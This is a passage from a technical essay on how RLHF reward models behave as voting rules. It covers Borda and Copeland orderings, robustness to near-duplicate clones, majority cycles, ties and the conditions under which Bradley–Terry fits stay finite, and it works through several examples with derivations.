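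Length correction also changes the totals for answers. *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms* (2025) averages each response's log-probabilities before adding up the results by meaning, whereas *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* adds up the uncorrected probabilities. In the yes-or-no example, suppose "no" is one token long and each wording of yes is three. Ignoring the other texts, yes has 62.5% of the uncorrected total. After averaging, each wording of yes scores 0.05^(1/3), or about 0.37, and "no" still scores 0.30, so yes gets 92% of the total. The 92% no longer describes how often users receive yes, because the model doesn't sample from the averaged scores.

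### Token sequences and hidden reasoning

Even a single text can correspond to several token sequences. If a vocabulary contains "door", "bell" and "doorbell", a model can produce "doorbell" as one token or as two, and the reader sees no difference. A string of 20 characters can be divided into tokens in up to 2¹⁹, or 524,288, ways. The probability of the string is the sum of the probabilities of all the token sequences that spell it.

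Suppose one string has a single token sequence with probability 0.30, and another has two with probabilities 0.29 and 0.02. The second string is more probable, at 0.31, even though the first has the most probable sequence (own derivation). Training texts are normally split into tokens in one standard way, so the alternative splits probably add little and matter mainly when two strings are close in probability.

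Hidden reasoning creates a much larger sum. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought z before its final answer y, and users may see only the answer. By the ordinary rules of probability, the answer's probability is

π(y|x) = Σ_z π(z|x) · π(y|x, z),

where the sum covers every chain the model could write. The number of chains is far too large to calculate this exactly. Developers can estimate it by sampling N chains and averaging π(y|x, z) over them, or by counting how often each answer appears.

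Estimating which of two answers is more probable takes many samples when their probabilities are close. If the probabilities are 0.30 and 0.29, counting answers takes about 24,000 chains to separate them by two standard errors (own derivation). Averaging π(y|x, z) over the chains can be more efficient, but it helps little if each chain nearly determines the answer.

The most probable chain may also lead to an answer that isn't the most probable one, for the same reason that "no" came first among the texts. One chain leading to "no" can be more probable than any one of a thousand chains leading to "yes", even if "yes" is more probable in total. If annotators compare only final answers, y in their comparisons is an answer, but the model directly computes the probability of an answer together with its chain. A definition of a reasoning model's policy ranking therefore has to specify whether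 it orders answers or answers with their chains.

### Near-duplicates as clones

Rewording also affects the reward model, because the comparison data can contain many versions of one answer. Voting theorists call a set of near-duplicate candidates clones if no voter ranks any other candidate between them. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing a clone never changes whether a candidate outside the set wins, or whether some member of the set wins.

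The five-person colour profile already contains clones, because red and green are next to each other on every ballot (own derivation). The duplication is more natural if green is replaced with crimson. Blue beats red by 3 to 2 when they are the only options, but adding crimson makes red win the Borda count, because all five people prefer red to crimson and only three prefer blue to crimson.

Procaccia and colleagues adapt the requirement to RLHF, where exact copies are rare but paraphrases are common. They place responses in a space with a measure of distance. A reward-learning method is robust to approximate clones if, for every set of candidates M and every tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 with the following property. Add a response x′ within ε of some x in M, and let r and r′ be the rewards learned before and after. Then

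|r′(x) − r′(x′)| ≤ δ, and |r(z) − r′(z)| ≤ δ for every z in M.

So the copy and the original must get almost the same reward, and adding the copy must not change any existing reward much. This is stricter than the voting requirement, which limits only changes to the winner. The reward requirement applies only when the data match the population's true preference rates, because in a small dataset, comparisons with a near-copy can add useful information.

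Standard Bradley–Terry fitting fails this test because it orders responses by their average win rate, which is essentially their Borda score. Procaccia and colleagues prove this with an example of three groups of annotators, who make up 40%, 30% and 30% of the population. Overall, a beats b in 64% of comparisons, b beats c in 64%, and c beats a in 55%. The first two columns below give the average win rates before and after adding an exact copy of c, counting a comparison of a response with itself as half a win.

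| Response | Without the copy | With a copy of c | With the copy, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| b | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

The copy moves first place from a to b because b does well against c, and c now counts twice. Nobody's opinion of a or b has changed. These preferences form a majority cycle, but the failure doesn't depend on one, since blue is a Condorcet winner in the colour example.

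### Weighting by similarity

The last column uses the repair that Procaccia and colleagues propose. They give each response y a weight w(y), the share of the whole space of possible responses that lies closer to y than to any other candidate. They then minimise

−Σ w(y) w(y′) p(y ≻ y′) log σ(r(y) − r(y′)) + (λ/2) Σ w(y) r(y)²,

where p(y ≻ y′) is the share of comparisons that y wins against y′, and the λ term keeps the rewards from growing without limit. The resulting rewards follow the weighted average win rate, Σ w(y′) p(y ≻ y′). If a, b and c each represent a third of the space, and c shares its third with the copy, the original win rates return (own derivation). Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust to approximate clones if annotators' rewards change only gradually with distance.

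They also tried it on responses to "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator who valued food, art and romance differently. With the ordinary loss, romance got the highest average reward on the original data, but art did after the researchers added near-copies. With the weighted loss, the averages stayed roughly the same. The experiment shows that the problem can occur in text. It doesn't show how often the problem occurs in real preference data, as Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge, because the annotators were simulated and the copies were added deliberately.

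Adding a near-copy of a response can shift almost all of the original's weight to the copy. In one of their illustrations, the space is a square with candidates at three corners, and the candidate at (1, 1) has a weight of 0.375. After they add a near-copy at (0.9, 1), the copy has a weight of 0.395 and the original only 0.025. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, object that close neighbours can get entirely different weights and that the weights jump when two items coincide. With ideal data this hardly affects the rewards, because annotators treat the two responses alike. With few comparisons, though, nearly all the influence could pass to a copy whose win rates are mostly noise. Berriaud and Wattenhofer also warn that an attacker could use near-copies to draw weight away from the originals.

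Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that no weighting meets every natural requirement. Suppose one response stands apart and three others form a cluster, which gets half the total weight. If the three are equally far from one another, symmetry suggests giving each 1/6. If two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, we could count those two as one response, giving the third 1/4 and the pair 1/8 each. Both clusters can be as compact as we like, so nearly identical texts get quite different weights. Berriaud and Wattenhofer choose to treat close neighbours alike. They drop the requirement that a group's total weight stay fixed, and require only that adding a clone leave the weights of distant items almost unchanged.

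All these methods need someone to choose the measure of distance. An embedding might place "take this with food" and "don't take this with food" close together because they share most of their words, although one could be dangerous advice. Annotators' rewards would then change sharply over a short distance, and the guarantee would be of little use. Halpern and colleagues say the protection depends on the chosen embedding, distance and space of responses. Developers therefore no longer have to find every duplicate, but they do have to decide when two responses count as close.

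Even with a robust reward model, different wordings of the same answer compete for probability in the policy. Ten wordings of "yes" can have equal rewards and still split the probability of yes, leaving "no" at the top of the policy ranking. Procaccia and colleagues suggest clustering similar responses into "meta-alternatives" before fitting rewards, partly because each cluster would then appear in more comparisons than a single response does. The candidates would then be closer to answers than to texts, but the clustering method would determine which answers exist.

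## Which voting rule is hidden in the reward model?

The clone examples relied on the fact that Bradley–Terry fitting orders responses by their average win rate, or Borda score. This holds even if annotators' preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, but it depends on three demanding conditions. Developers must know exactly what share of annotators prefers each response to every other, the reward model must be free to give each response any score, and the compared pairs must be sampled in a particular way. If one of these conditions fails, the reward model may follow a different voting rule.

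### The Borda theorem

Fix a prompt, and suppose that developers draw both responses in each comparison independently from the same distribution D. Let P(y ≻ z) be the share of annotators who prefer y to z, and count a response against itself as half a win. The Borda score of y is its chance of beating a response drawn from D:

Borda(y) = Σ_z D(z) · P(y ≻ z).

With unlimited data, the Bradley–Terry loss is

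L(r) = −Σ_y Σ_z D(y) D(z) · P(y ≻ z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)).

According to the theorem, if finite rewards minimise this loss, y has a higher reward than z exactly when y has a higher Borda score. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof.

At a minimum, the derivative of L with respect to each reward is zero. The reward r(y) appears in L both where y beats some z and where some z beats y. The derivative of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), and 1 − σ(−t) = σ(t), so the two terms for each z combine to give

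∂L/∂r(y) = D(y) · Σ_z D(z) · [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)].

Setting this to zero and dividing by D(y), which is positive for any response that developers sample, gives

Σ_z D(z) · σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Borda(y).

The left side is the average win rate that the rewards predict for y. The fitted model therefore gets every response's average win rate exactly right, although it may be wrong about every individual pair.

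We still have to show that a higher average win rate means a higher reward. Let f(t) = Σ_z D(z) · σ(t − r(z)), so that Borda(y) = f(r(y)). Because σ is strictly increasing, so is f. The same f applies to every response, so sorting responses by reward gives the same order as sorting them by Borda score. The argument holds even if P has cycles or doesn't fit any model of choice.

The result is much older than RLHF. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation for win rates to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on calculating tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952 and Ford in 1957, but they and later writers assumed that the true win probabilities follow the model. Anderson and colleagues dropped that assumption in 2009.

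Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied the theorem to RLHF. They assume that developers sample all pairs equally often, and they add a penalty, (λ/2) Σ r(y)², so that the loss has exactly one minimum. The penalty adds a multiple of r(y) to the left side of the equation. That side still increases with r(y), so the order stays the same. If developers sample some responses more often than others, they have to weight the penalty in the same way. Otherwise f would differ between responses and the last step of the proof would fail (own derivation).

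### Why red comes first

In the five-person colour profile from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, red leads the Borda count with 7 wins to blue's 6 and green's 2. If developers sample the three colours equally often, the equations above give rewards of about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green (own derivation). These rewards predict the following choices:

| Comparison | Annotators' choices | Predicted choices |
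|---|---|---|
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over red | 60% | 42% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

Each prediction is wrong by about 18 percentage points, but the averages are right. Red wins 100% of its comparisons with green and 40% of those with blue, an average of 70%. The model predicts 82% and 58%, which also average 70%. Blue is the Condorcet winner, but it gets a lower reward than red because red's unanimous win over green outweighs its narrow loss to blue.

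Red leads blue only narrowly. Requiring the two colours to have equal rewards raises the minimum loss by just 0.9%. If each comparison is judged by a different annotator drawn at random from this population, separating the two colours' Borda scores by two standard errors takes about 120 comparisons of each pair (own derivation). With only a few dozen comparisons of each pair, chance could easily put blue first.

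Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda score equals its average percentile in the annotators' individual rankings. Suppose five people rank three responses, and red is first for two people and second for three, while blue is first for three and last for two. Red gets the higher Borda score, although three of the five prefer blue. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability over strong support from a narrower majority. They also report the standard criticism that it can favour bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

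Percentiles leave out how strongly people feel. In one of Siththaranjan and colleagues' examples, 60% of annotators value response a at 10 and the rest value it at 0. For response b, 90% value it at 3 and the rest at 1, and everyone values response c at 2. Response a has the highest average value, 6, and 60% of annotators prefer it to each of the others. The reward model nevertheless ranks b first, because 90% prefer b to c, which gives b the highest Borda score, 0.60 against 0.57 for a.

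Annotators can also exploit the rule, as Siththaranjan and colleagues warn. If the three people who like blue best falsely claim to prefer green to red, the wins become 6 for blue, 5 for green and 4 for red, so their favourite comes first (own derivation).

To check the theorem, Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted rewards to simulated choices among alternatives numbered from 0 to 1. An alternative numbered *a* had value *a* if *a* was below 0.8. Above 0.8, its value was 2*a* or 0, depending on a coin flip that wasn't in the reward model's input. The average value keeps rising steadily past 0.8, but the Borda score drops at that point from about 0.90 to 0.45 (own derivation), because half the time the alternatives above 0.8 rank near the bottom. The fitted rewards closely followed the Borda score.

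Their experiment with language models used a public dataset in which half the comparisons are based on which response is more helpful and half on which is less harmful, so the dataset in effect has two voters with different priorities. The researchers tested reward models on pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get a chatbot to produce harmful text. The model trained only on the helpfulness data gave the harmful response a higher reward 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the one trained only on the harmlessness data and 25.1% for the one trained on both. This shows that a single reward model can blend conflicting standards into a compromise, but it doesn't test whether the compromise follows the Borda order, because the researchers didn't measure the responses' win rates.

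### Sampling can change the winner

The Borda score depends on D, the distribution from which developers draw responses. In the colour example, red's score exceeds blue's by

0.5 · D(green) − 0.1.

Red therefore comes first only if green makes up more than 20% of the sampled responses (own derivation). With less green, blue comes first, even though the annotators' preferences are the same. In the pipeline Xiao and colleagues describe, the responses come from the supervised fine-tuned model, so how often that model answers "green" can determine whether the reward model scores red or blue higher.

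Developers may also choose pairs without drawing the two responses independently. The number of comparisons between y and z, n(y, z), then replaces D(y)D(z) in the loss, and the equation for each response becomes

Σ_z n(y, z) · [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)] = 0.

The weights now depend on y as well as z, so there may be no single function f that covers all responses. The rewards still match each response's total wins, but one response can face different opponents from another.

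Suppose 60% of annotators prefer X to Y, 90% prefer Y to Z, and 90% prefer Z to X. With equal numbers of comparisons, the Borda order is Y, Z, X. Now suppose developers never compare X with Z. *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) shows that when a response is compared with only one other, the reward gap between them matches the observed share exactly. X is therefore 0.41 above Y, and Y is 2.20 above Z, so X moves from last place to first (own derivation). Raw win rates would put Y first, since Y wins 65% of its comparisons and X wins 60%, but X gets the higher reward because its only opponent was strong.

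Noothigattu and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry fitting and a large family of similar methods can contradict a ranking that majorities support on every pair. Ge and colleagues point out in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this counterexample relies on some pairs being compared more often than others, but balancing the data wouldn't remove the problem. In the colour example, majorities support the order blue, red, green, yet the rewards put red first even when every pair is compared equally often.

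Some guarantees hold even with uneven sampling. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that adding a comparison in which y beats z never lowers y's reward relative to any other response and never raises z's. But it can still affect responses outside the comparison. In one of their simulations with a related model of choice, adding wins for b over c reverses the order of a and d. They also prove that y can't rank below z if y beats z more often than not and has more wins and fewer losses than z against every other response.

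### What majority labels do

Developers can replace the votes on each pair with a single label for the majority's choice. P(y ≻ z) is then 1 if y wins the majority and 0 if it loses, and a response's Borda score becomes the share of other candidates that it beats by majority. With equal sampling, the same proof therefore gives the Copeland order, as Xiao and colleagues show. Blue beats two colours, red one and green none, so the order is blue, red, green. (Blue now wins every comparison, so its best reward is infinite unless the loss includes a penalty. Adding a penalty with λ = 0.1 to the sum over the three pairs gives rewards of about 1.76, 0 and −1.76.)

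Halpern and colleagues write that many prominent systems use majority labels. This changes the winner in the colour example and treats a 51% majority the same as a unanimous vote, though developers may see it as removing noise.

When one annotator judges each comparison, the labels are also all 0 or 1, which is why Xiao and colleagues find that ordinary reward learning follows the Copeland rule in that case. But their result concerns the majority among the recorded labels, which here is one person's choice. Suppose that developers pick a member of the five-person group at random for each pair. Red always beats green, while blue has a 60% chance of beating red and an independent 60% chance of beating green. Blue, the population's Condorcet winner, then comes first in 36% of such datasets. Red comes first in 40%, and in the remaining 24% the labels form a cycle and the three colours tie (own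 derivation).

Reward models also learn from many prompts at once. If the dataset contains thousands of prompts so similar that the reward model treats them as one, their combined labels favor red over green nearly 100% of the time and blue over each of the others about 60% of the time. The fitted rewards then follow the ordinary Borda order, with red first (own derivation). One annotator per comparison therefore leads to the Copeland rule only to the extent that the reward model can score each prompt's responses separately.

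### Rewards that are not free

A real reward model's scores can't vary independently, because they all depend on the same parameters. Suppose the reward is θ times a response's length in hundreds of words. Everyone prefers a 100-word response to a 110-word one that adds a mistake, but 80% prefer a 300-word response to either. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best-fitting θ is about 0.67 (own derivation). The 110-word response therefore gets a higher reward than the 100-word one, although every annotator prefers the 100-word one. This couldn't happen if the scores could vary independently, because the unanimously preferred response would also have the higher Borda score.

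A reward based only on length can't express these annotators' preferences. Ge and colleagues show that unanimity can fail even when the reward model can express every annotator's preferences. They describe each response by a list of numbers, called features, and compute its reward as a weighted sum of them. This corresponds to training only the last layer of a reward model. Each annotator's ranking also comes from some choice of weights.

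*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) simulates their construction. Three responses have features a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). Each has a near-copy, a′ = (1.99, 1), b′ = (0.99, 1) and c′ = (−0.01, 0.02). Sixty percent of annotators weight the features by (1, 1), and the other 40% by (−1, 0). Both groups value c′ at 0.01 more than c, so everyone prefers c′ to c.

The groups disagree about every pair among a, b and c. Fitting those three responses alone gives weights of about (0.27, 0), so the second feature has no effect on the reward. Adding the copies changes the weights only to about (0.26, 0.02), because c′ and c have nearly identical features and the single comparison between them has little effect on the loss. The reward of c′ is then about 0.002 lower than that of c (own derivation). The model could have used the weights (1, 1), which satisfy unanimity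 and agree with every majority, but they have a higher loss.

The reversal in this example is very small. The fitted model predicts that c′ will beat c 49.9% of the time, when the true figure is 100%. A reward gap of 0.002 would hardly affect the trained policy. The example disproves the general guarantee, but it doesn't show that large violations are common.

Ge and colleagues find that using majority labels restores agreement with a ranking that majorities support on every pair, if the reward model can express that ranking. But no rule that uses only majority labels and returns a linear reward can always respect unanimity. They propose a modified Copeland rule that satisfies both requirements. In the simulation in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, this rule respects unanimity on one pair, but the response it ranks first still has a value of −2 to the 40% minority, the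 same as under ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting.

### Larger models and better data

In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the failure can still occur with more flexible reward models. These include polynomials of any fixed degree, and neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitable limits on their parameters. The polynomial construction for degree d uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses. A more flexible model can therefore handle any particular small example, but each fixed degree still fails on some larger example.

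They explain the failure as features competing for a limited total weight. For example, an annotator with weights (0.5, 1) prefers a = (1, 0) to c = (−0.01, 0.01), and c to b = (0, 0). If the fitted weights must have length 1, the best fit is close to (1, 0), because the comparisons that a wins involve large differences in the first feature. This gives b a higher reward than c. With several annotators, no explicit limit is necessary, because large weights produce confident predictions about disputed pairs, which increases the loss.

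Hollender and Kraiczy apply unanimity to written principles instead of human annotators, treating "be helpful" and "be harmless" as two voters. Unanimity may be too rare among annotators to matter, but two principles can easily agree about a pair of responses. A reward model then violates unanimity if it gives the higher reward to the response that is both less helpful and more harmful.

They also show that unanimity is restored when rewards are linear and the feature differences between compared responses all have the same length and point in every direction equally often. This follows from symmetry (own derivation). Each annotator's choices pull the fitted weights towards that annotator's own weights, and no direction has more influence than another. The fitted weights therefore point in the same direction as the average of the annotators' weights, after each annotator's weights are rescaled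 to length 1. If every annotator prefers y to z, the fitted weights also give y the higher reward.

In the six-response example, the average is about (0.02, 0.42), which correctly puts c′ above c. The same averaging can overrule a majority, because the 40% group pulls the weights away from those of the 60% group. Hollender and Kraiczy likewise find that this kind of data doesn't guarantee agreement with majorities. They present the result as a reason to study how developers select and weight data, since comparisons in real datasets aren't spread so evenly.

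### Which responses the reward model can tell apart

The features also determine how many candidates the reward model distinguishes, because responses with identical features must get the same reward. Suppose that developers sample responses as in the Borda theorem and that the model can give each group of responses with identical features any reward. Adding up the equations for a group's members then shows that the rewards order the groups by their members' average Borda score, weighted by how often developers sample each member (own derivation).

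This can change the winner again. Under equal sampling, the Borda scores are 0.63 for red, 0.57 for blue and 0.30 for green. A reward model that can't distinguish red from green gives both a reward based on their average, 0.47, so blue comes first. The less detailed representation happens to select the Condorcet winner, because it removes the advantage red gets from beating green.

In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart examine how features affect a reward model's fit. They compare the model's loss with the lowest loss possible for a predictor that knows the true share for every pair. The difference is exactly the sum of an "embedding loss", which measures the information lost by treating different responses as identical, and an "agreement cost", which measures how badly a single list of scores fits the preferences that remain visible.

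Their example has three responses whose comparisons form a cycle: y1 beats y2, y2 beats y3, and y3 beats y1, each with a share of two thirds. If the features can't separate y1 from y3, the reward model gives both the same score, even though annotators prefer y3. If the features separate all three, the model can represent each comparison on its own, but no set of scores fits the whole cycle. In both cases the best prediction is 50% for every pair, with an excess loss of about 0.057 per comparison of two different responses (own derivation). The richer features turn all of the embedding loss into agreement cost and leave the total unchanged.

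In experiments on three preference datasets, Dong and colleagues found that the total was often lowest with a moderate number of features. Cycles alone can't explain why richer features would do worse. If richer features preserve every distinction that simpler ones make, and the model can map them to any scores, it can always reproduce the simpler model's rewards, so its lowest possible loss on the full population can't be higher (own derivation). Something else must contribute, such as limited data, imperfect training or restrictions on the scores.

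## Does the reward model itself give a strict ranking?

Xiao and colleagues define reward learning as a rule that returns a strict ranking, but one of their examples contradicts this. For the three-way cycle described earlier (y1 beats y2, y2 beats y3, y3 beats y1), they state that RLHF would give all three responses the same reward, which is a tie. They use the example to show that reward learning can override a unanimous preference, since the only recorded comparison of y1 with y2 favours y1.

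With equal rewards, each response has a 50% chance of winning each of its two comparisons, so it should win one on average, and each did win one. Renaming y1 as y2, y2 as y3 and y3 as y1 leaves the three comparisons unchanged, so a rule that treats all responses alike has no basis for putting any of them first (own derivation).

Xiao and colleagues also prove a general theorem that reward learning gives equal rewards to responses that annotators treat in the same way. Their definition of "equally preferred" is too broad as written. It requires only that swapping two responses on every ballot gives a profile that matches the original after some renaming, and any two responses meet this condition because the names can be swapped back. The theorem holds if we instead require a renaming that turns one response into the other and leaves the collection of ballots unchanged (own derivation). With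 that correction, the paper proves that ties occur, even though one of its definitions rules them out.

### A tie without a cycle

Two responses can get the same reward even when the majority preferences don't form a cycle. In the five-person colour profile, suppose one of the two people who rank red first moves blue above green. Red then has 5 wins over green and 2 over blue, while blue has 3 over red and 4 over green. Both have 7 wins, so with equal sampling they get the same reward, about 2.20 if green's is 0 (own derivation). Blue is still the Condorcet winner, and majorities still rank the colours blue, red, green.

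This tie disappears if green makes up slightly more or less than a third of the sampled responses. Exact ties occur mostly in small groups, and in a large population with varied opinions one would be a coincidence. If five annotators ranked three responses at random, any two given responses would have equal Borda scores in 880 of the 7,776 possible profiles, or 11% (own derivation).

A neural reward model will also rarely reproduce a tie exactly. It usually computes the reward from the final hidden state, so by the earlier argument about transformers, different texts almost certainly get different rewards when training starts. As with the policy's probabilities, the random seed can then determine the order of two responses that ought to tie. If the rewards do tie exactly, the reference model determines which response the policy makes more probable. The rest of this section covers the rewards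 that minimise the loss, because Xiao and colleagues' claim is about those.

### When the best rewards are finite

The loss may have no minimum. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, state the condition that Ford found in 1957. The loss has a minimum at finite rewards, and only their differences matter, if the responses cannot be divided into two groups such that one group won every comparison between them.

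We can express Ford's condition using a graph with an arrow from each response to every response it has beaten at least once. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) states that a unique finite fit exists if and only if this graph is strongly connected, meaning that we can get from any response to any other by following the arrows.

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that one group always beats the other, and add the same positive amount to every reward in the winning group. Predictions within each group stay the same, and every prediction between the groups improves. We can repeat this forever, so no finite rewards minimize the loss. If the arrows also lead back, a very large gap between the groups' rewards makes at least one recorded win nearly impossible under the model. This raises the loss, which stops the gap from widening.

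In the original colour profile, green beats only blue, and only for two of the five annotators. Those two votes keep green's reward finite. If both annotators moved blue above green, green would never win, so its reward would fall without limit, while blue's would settle 0.41 above red's (own derivation).

Butler and Whelan show what happens to each pair when the condition fails:

- If the arrows lead both ways between two responses, the gap between their rewards is finite.
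- If they lead only from y to z, the fitted probability that y beats z is 1, and the gap grows without limit.
- If they lead neither way, the data leave the gap undetermined.

For example, if A beats B and C but nobody compares B with C, the data are equally consistent with B above C and C above B. Whether the data settle the order therefore depends on the outcomes of the comparisons as well as on whether they link all the responses, as *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) also points out.

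Many preference datasets contain two responses to each prompt and one label saying which is preferred. If the reward model could score every response freely, no finite gap between the two scores would fit the label best, and the data would not determine how responses to different prompts compare. In practice, shared parameters, a limited number of training steps and penalties on large rewards help keep the scores finite.

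### One label for each pair

Xiao and colleagues explain RLHF's success with a theorem that assumes exactly one annotator judges each pair of responses. Different annotators may judge different pairs, and the labels may contain cycles. Reward learning is supposed to give a Condorcet winner the highest reward and to recover any strict ranking that agrees with all the labels.

Their proof, like that of the Borda theorem, requires each response's predicted number of wins to equal its actual number. But a Condorcet winner among n responses wins all n − 1 of its comparisons, while its predicted number of wins is a sum of n − 1 probabilities that are each below 1. The two numbers can't be equal, so the proof fails in exactly the cases the theorem covers (own derivation).

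Although the loss has no minimum here, the Condorcet winner must have the highest reward once training brings the summed loss within log 2, or about 0.69, of the lowest value it can approach. Each comparison that the Condorcet winner won adds −log σ(gap) to the loss, where the gap is the winner's reward minus its opponent's. This term is at least log 2 if the winner's reward isn't higher. Raising the winner's reward can bring all these terms toward zero without affecting the other comparisons, so if any opponent's reward were at least as high, the loss could still fall by log 2 or more. If the labels agree with a full ranking, the lowest value is zero, and any loss below 0.69 puts every pair in the right order (own derivation).

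Strictness is a separate matter. With three or more responses and one label for every pair, the rewards that minimise the loss can't be both finite and strict. There are two steps (own derivation):

1. Suppose the labels contain no cycle. The best response then has n − 1 wins, the next has n − 2, and so on down to 0. These scores are all different, but the best response never loses, so there is no finite fit.
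2. Suppose there is a finite fit. The arrows lead from any response to any other and back, so the labels contain a cycle. Every response also wins at least once and loses at least once, which leaves only the n − 2 scores from 1 to n − 2. At least two of the n responses must share a score, and equal scores give equal rewards.

With four responses there are only four possible patterns of wins. The last column gives their frequency if a fair coin decided every label.

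| Wins of the four responses | Finite fit? | All scores different? | Frequency with random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | no | yes | 37.5% |
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | no | no | 12.5% |
| 2, 2, 2, 0 | no | no | 12.5% |
| 2, 2, 1, 1 | yes | no | 37.5% |

In the bottom row, the two stronger responses both get a reward of about 1.10 and the two weaker ones both get 0. With nine responses and random labels, a finite fit exists about 93% of the time, and it always contains a tie. When no finite fit exists, it is usually because one response wins or loses all eight of its comparisons, which has a probability of about 2 × 9/2⁸, or 7%.

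Repeated judgements of the same pair can avoid the problem. In the original colour profile, the five annotators disagree about some pairs, so a colour can win 40% or 60% of the judgements instead of all or none. The resulting rewards are finite and all different.

### What a small penalty does

Siththaranjan and colleagues add the penalty (λ/2) Σ r(y)² to the loss, which keeps the rewards that minimize the loss finite for any λ above zero. As explained earlier, a response with more wins still gets a higher reward, and responses with equal wins get equal rewards. The penalty repairs the proof of Xiao and colleagues, and it makes the ranking strict if and only if the labels contain no cycle (own derivation).

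However, the size of the gaps then depends on λ. The majority labels in the colour example gave rewards of 1.76, 0 and −1.76 with λ = 0.1, but with λ = 0.01 they would give about 3.39, 0 and −3.39. The labels are the same, so the larger gaps don't mean that annotators feel more strongly. With a three-way cycle, all three rewards are 0 for every λ.

### How common are majority cycles?

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long et al., 2025) proves that, if no vote is tied, some reward function agrees with every majority if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. (Bradley–Terry fitting may still miss that function, as it does in the original colour profile.) The paper also shows that checking for cycles of three is enough to rule out longer ones. Suppose a longer cycle starts with y1 beating y2 and y2 beating y3. If y3 beats y1, those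 three form a cycle. If y1 beats y3, leaving out y2 gives a shorter cycle, and we can repeat this step until we reach a cycle of three.

When Liu and colleagues divided a population at random among the six possible rankings of three responses, about 6% of the divisions produced a cycle. For larger numbers of responses they prove a much stronger result. If at least three annotators each rank n responses at random, the probability of a cycle is at least

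1 − c₁ · e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The probability therefore approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. The theorem doesn't put a figure on the four to nine responses that an annotator might see, but a count of triples gives an idea. With three annotators, 12 of the 216 possible profiles for three responses contain a cycle, or 5.6%. Nine responses contain 84 triples, so on average about 4.7 of them would be cyclic (own derivation).

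Liu and colleagues extend the theorem from completely random rankings, which are unrealistic, to the Luce model, in which some responses are better than others. Each response has a weight, and an annotator builds a ranking from the top down by drawing responses with probability proportional to their weights. The extension requires the weights to stay within fixed bounds as the number of responses grows.

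The result is less damaging to reward models than it appears. Under the Luce model, an annotator ranks responses in the order they draw them, so y_i ranks above y_j with probability λ_i/(λ_i + λ_j). These are exactly Bradley–Terry probabilities, with rewards equal to the logarithms of the weights. A reward model therefore fits the population from which the annotators are sampled perfectly, and that population has no majority cycles. Cycles appear only because a small panel is an imperfect sample of the population (own derivation).

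With weights of 3, 2 and 1, for example, the majority preferences of three annotators form a cycle among three responses 3.3% of the time, and this probability falls towards zero as more annotators join. If the weights are equal, the population is evenly split on every pair, so chance decides each majority however large the panel is. The probability of a cycle rises from 5.6% with three annotators to about 8.8% with very many (own derivation; the limit is 2 · (1/8 + 3 · arcsin(−1/3)/(4π))).

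*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* cites the theorem as showing that cycles become almost certain as the number of annotators grows, but the theorem is about a growing number of responses. Under the Luce model with unequal weights, the probability of a cycle approaches zero as more annotators judge a fixed set of responses.

Annotators' preferences can also have structure that prevents cycles, which independent random rankings leave out. Suppose annotators differ only in how long they think an answer should be, and each prefers whichever answer is closer to their ideal length. With an odd number of annotators and no ties, the majority agrees on every pair with the annotator whose ideal length is the median, so the majority's preferences can't form a cycle, however many answers there are (own derivation). Preferences about real responses probably fall between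 this example and random rankings.

There is little evidence from real data about how often cycles occur. Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 work by Kurrild-Klitgaard as an example of cycles in real preferences, but cycles appear to be rare in national elections, where voters choose among far fewer options than a language model has possible responses. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* uses ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgements of chatbot dialogues, but it reports losses, not the frequency of cycles. Its agreement cost doesn't measure that frequency, because it can be positive without a cycle. For example, if 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer A to C, the majorities support the order A, B, C, but no rewards reproduce all three percentages, because the first two would require 69% to prefer A to C (own derivation).

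Other researchers have studied whether language models that act as judges have transitive preferences. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) notes that popular evaluation frameworks rank models by their win rates against a fixed baseline, which relies on the untested assumption that the judge's preferences are transitive. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) uses two public datasets and counts a violation whenever a judge prefers A to B and B to C but not A to C. This measures the consistency of a single judge. A majority cycle can arise even if every annotator is consistent, so these counts don't measure how often human majorities form one.

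### Does one label per pair describe practice?

Xiao and colleagues defend their assumption mainly by arguing that a second annotator for each comparison would double the cost. They also point to InstructGPT, whose labellers received four to nine responses to rank for each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 comparisons. They add that, to their knowledge, nothing requires a labeller to give a strict ranking.

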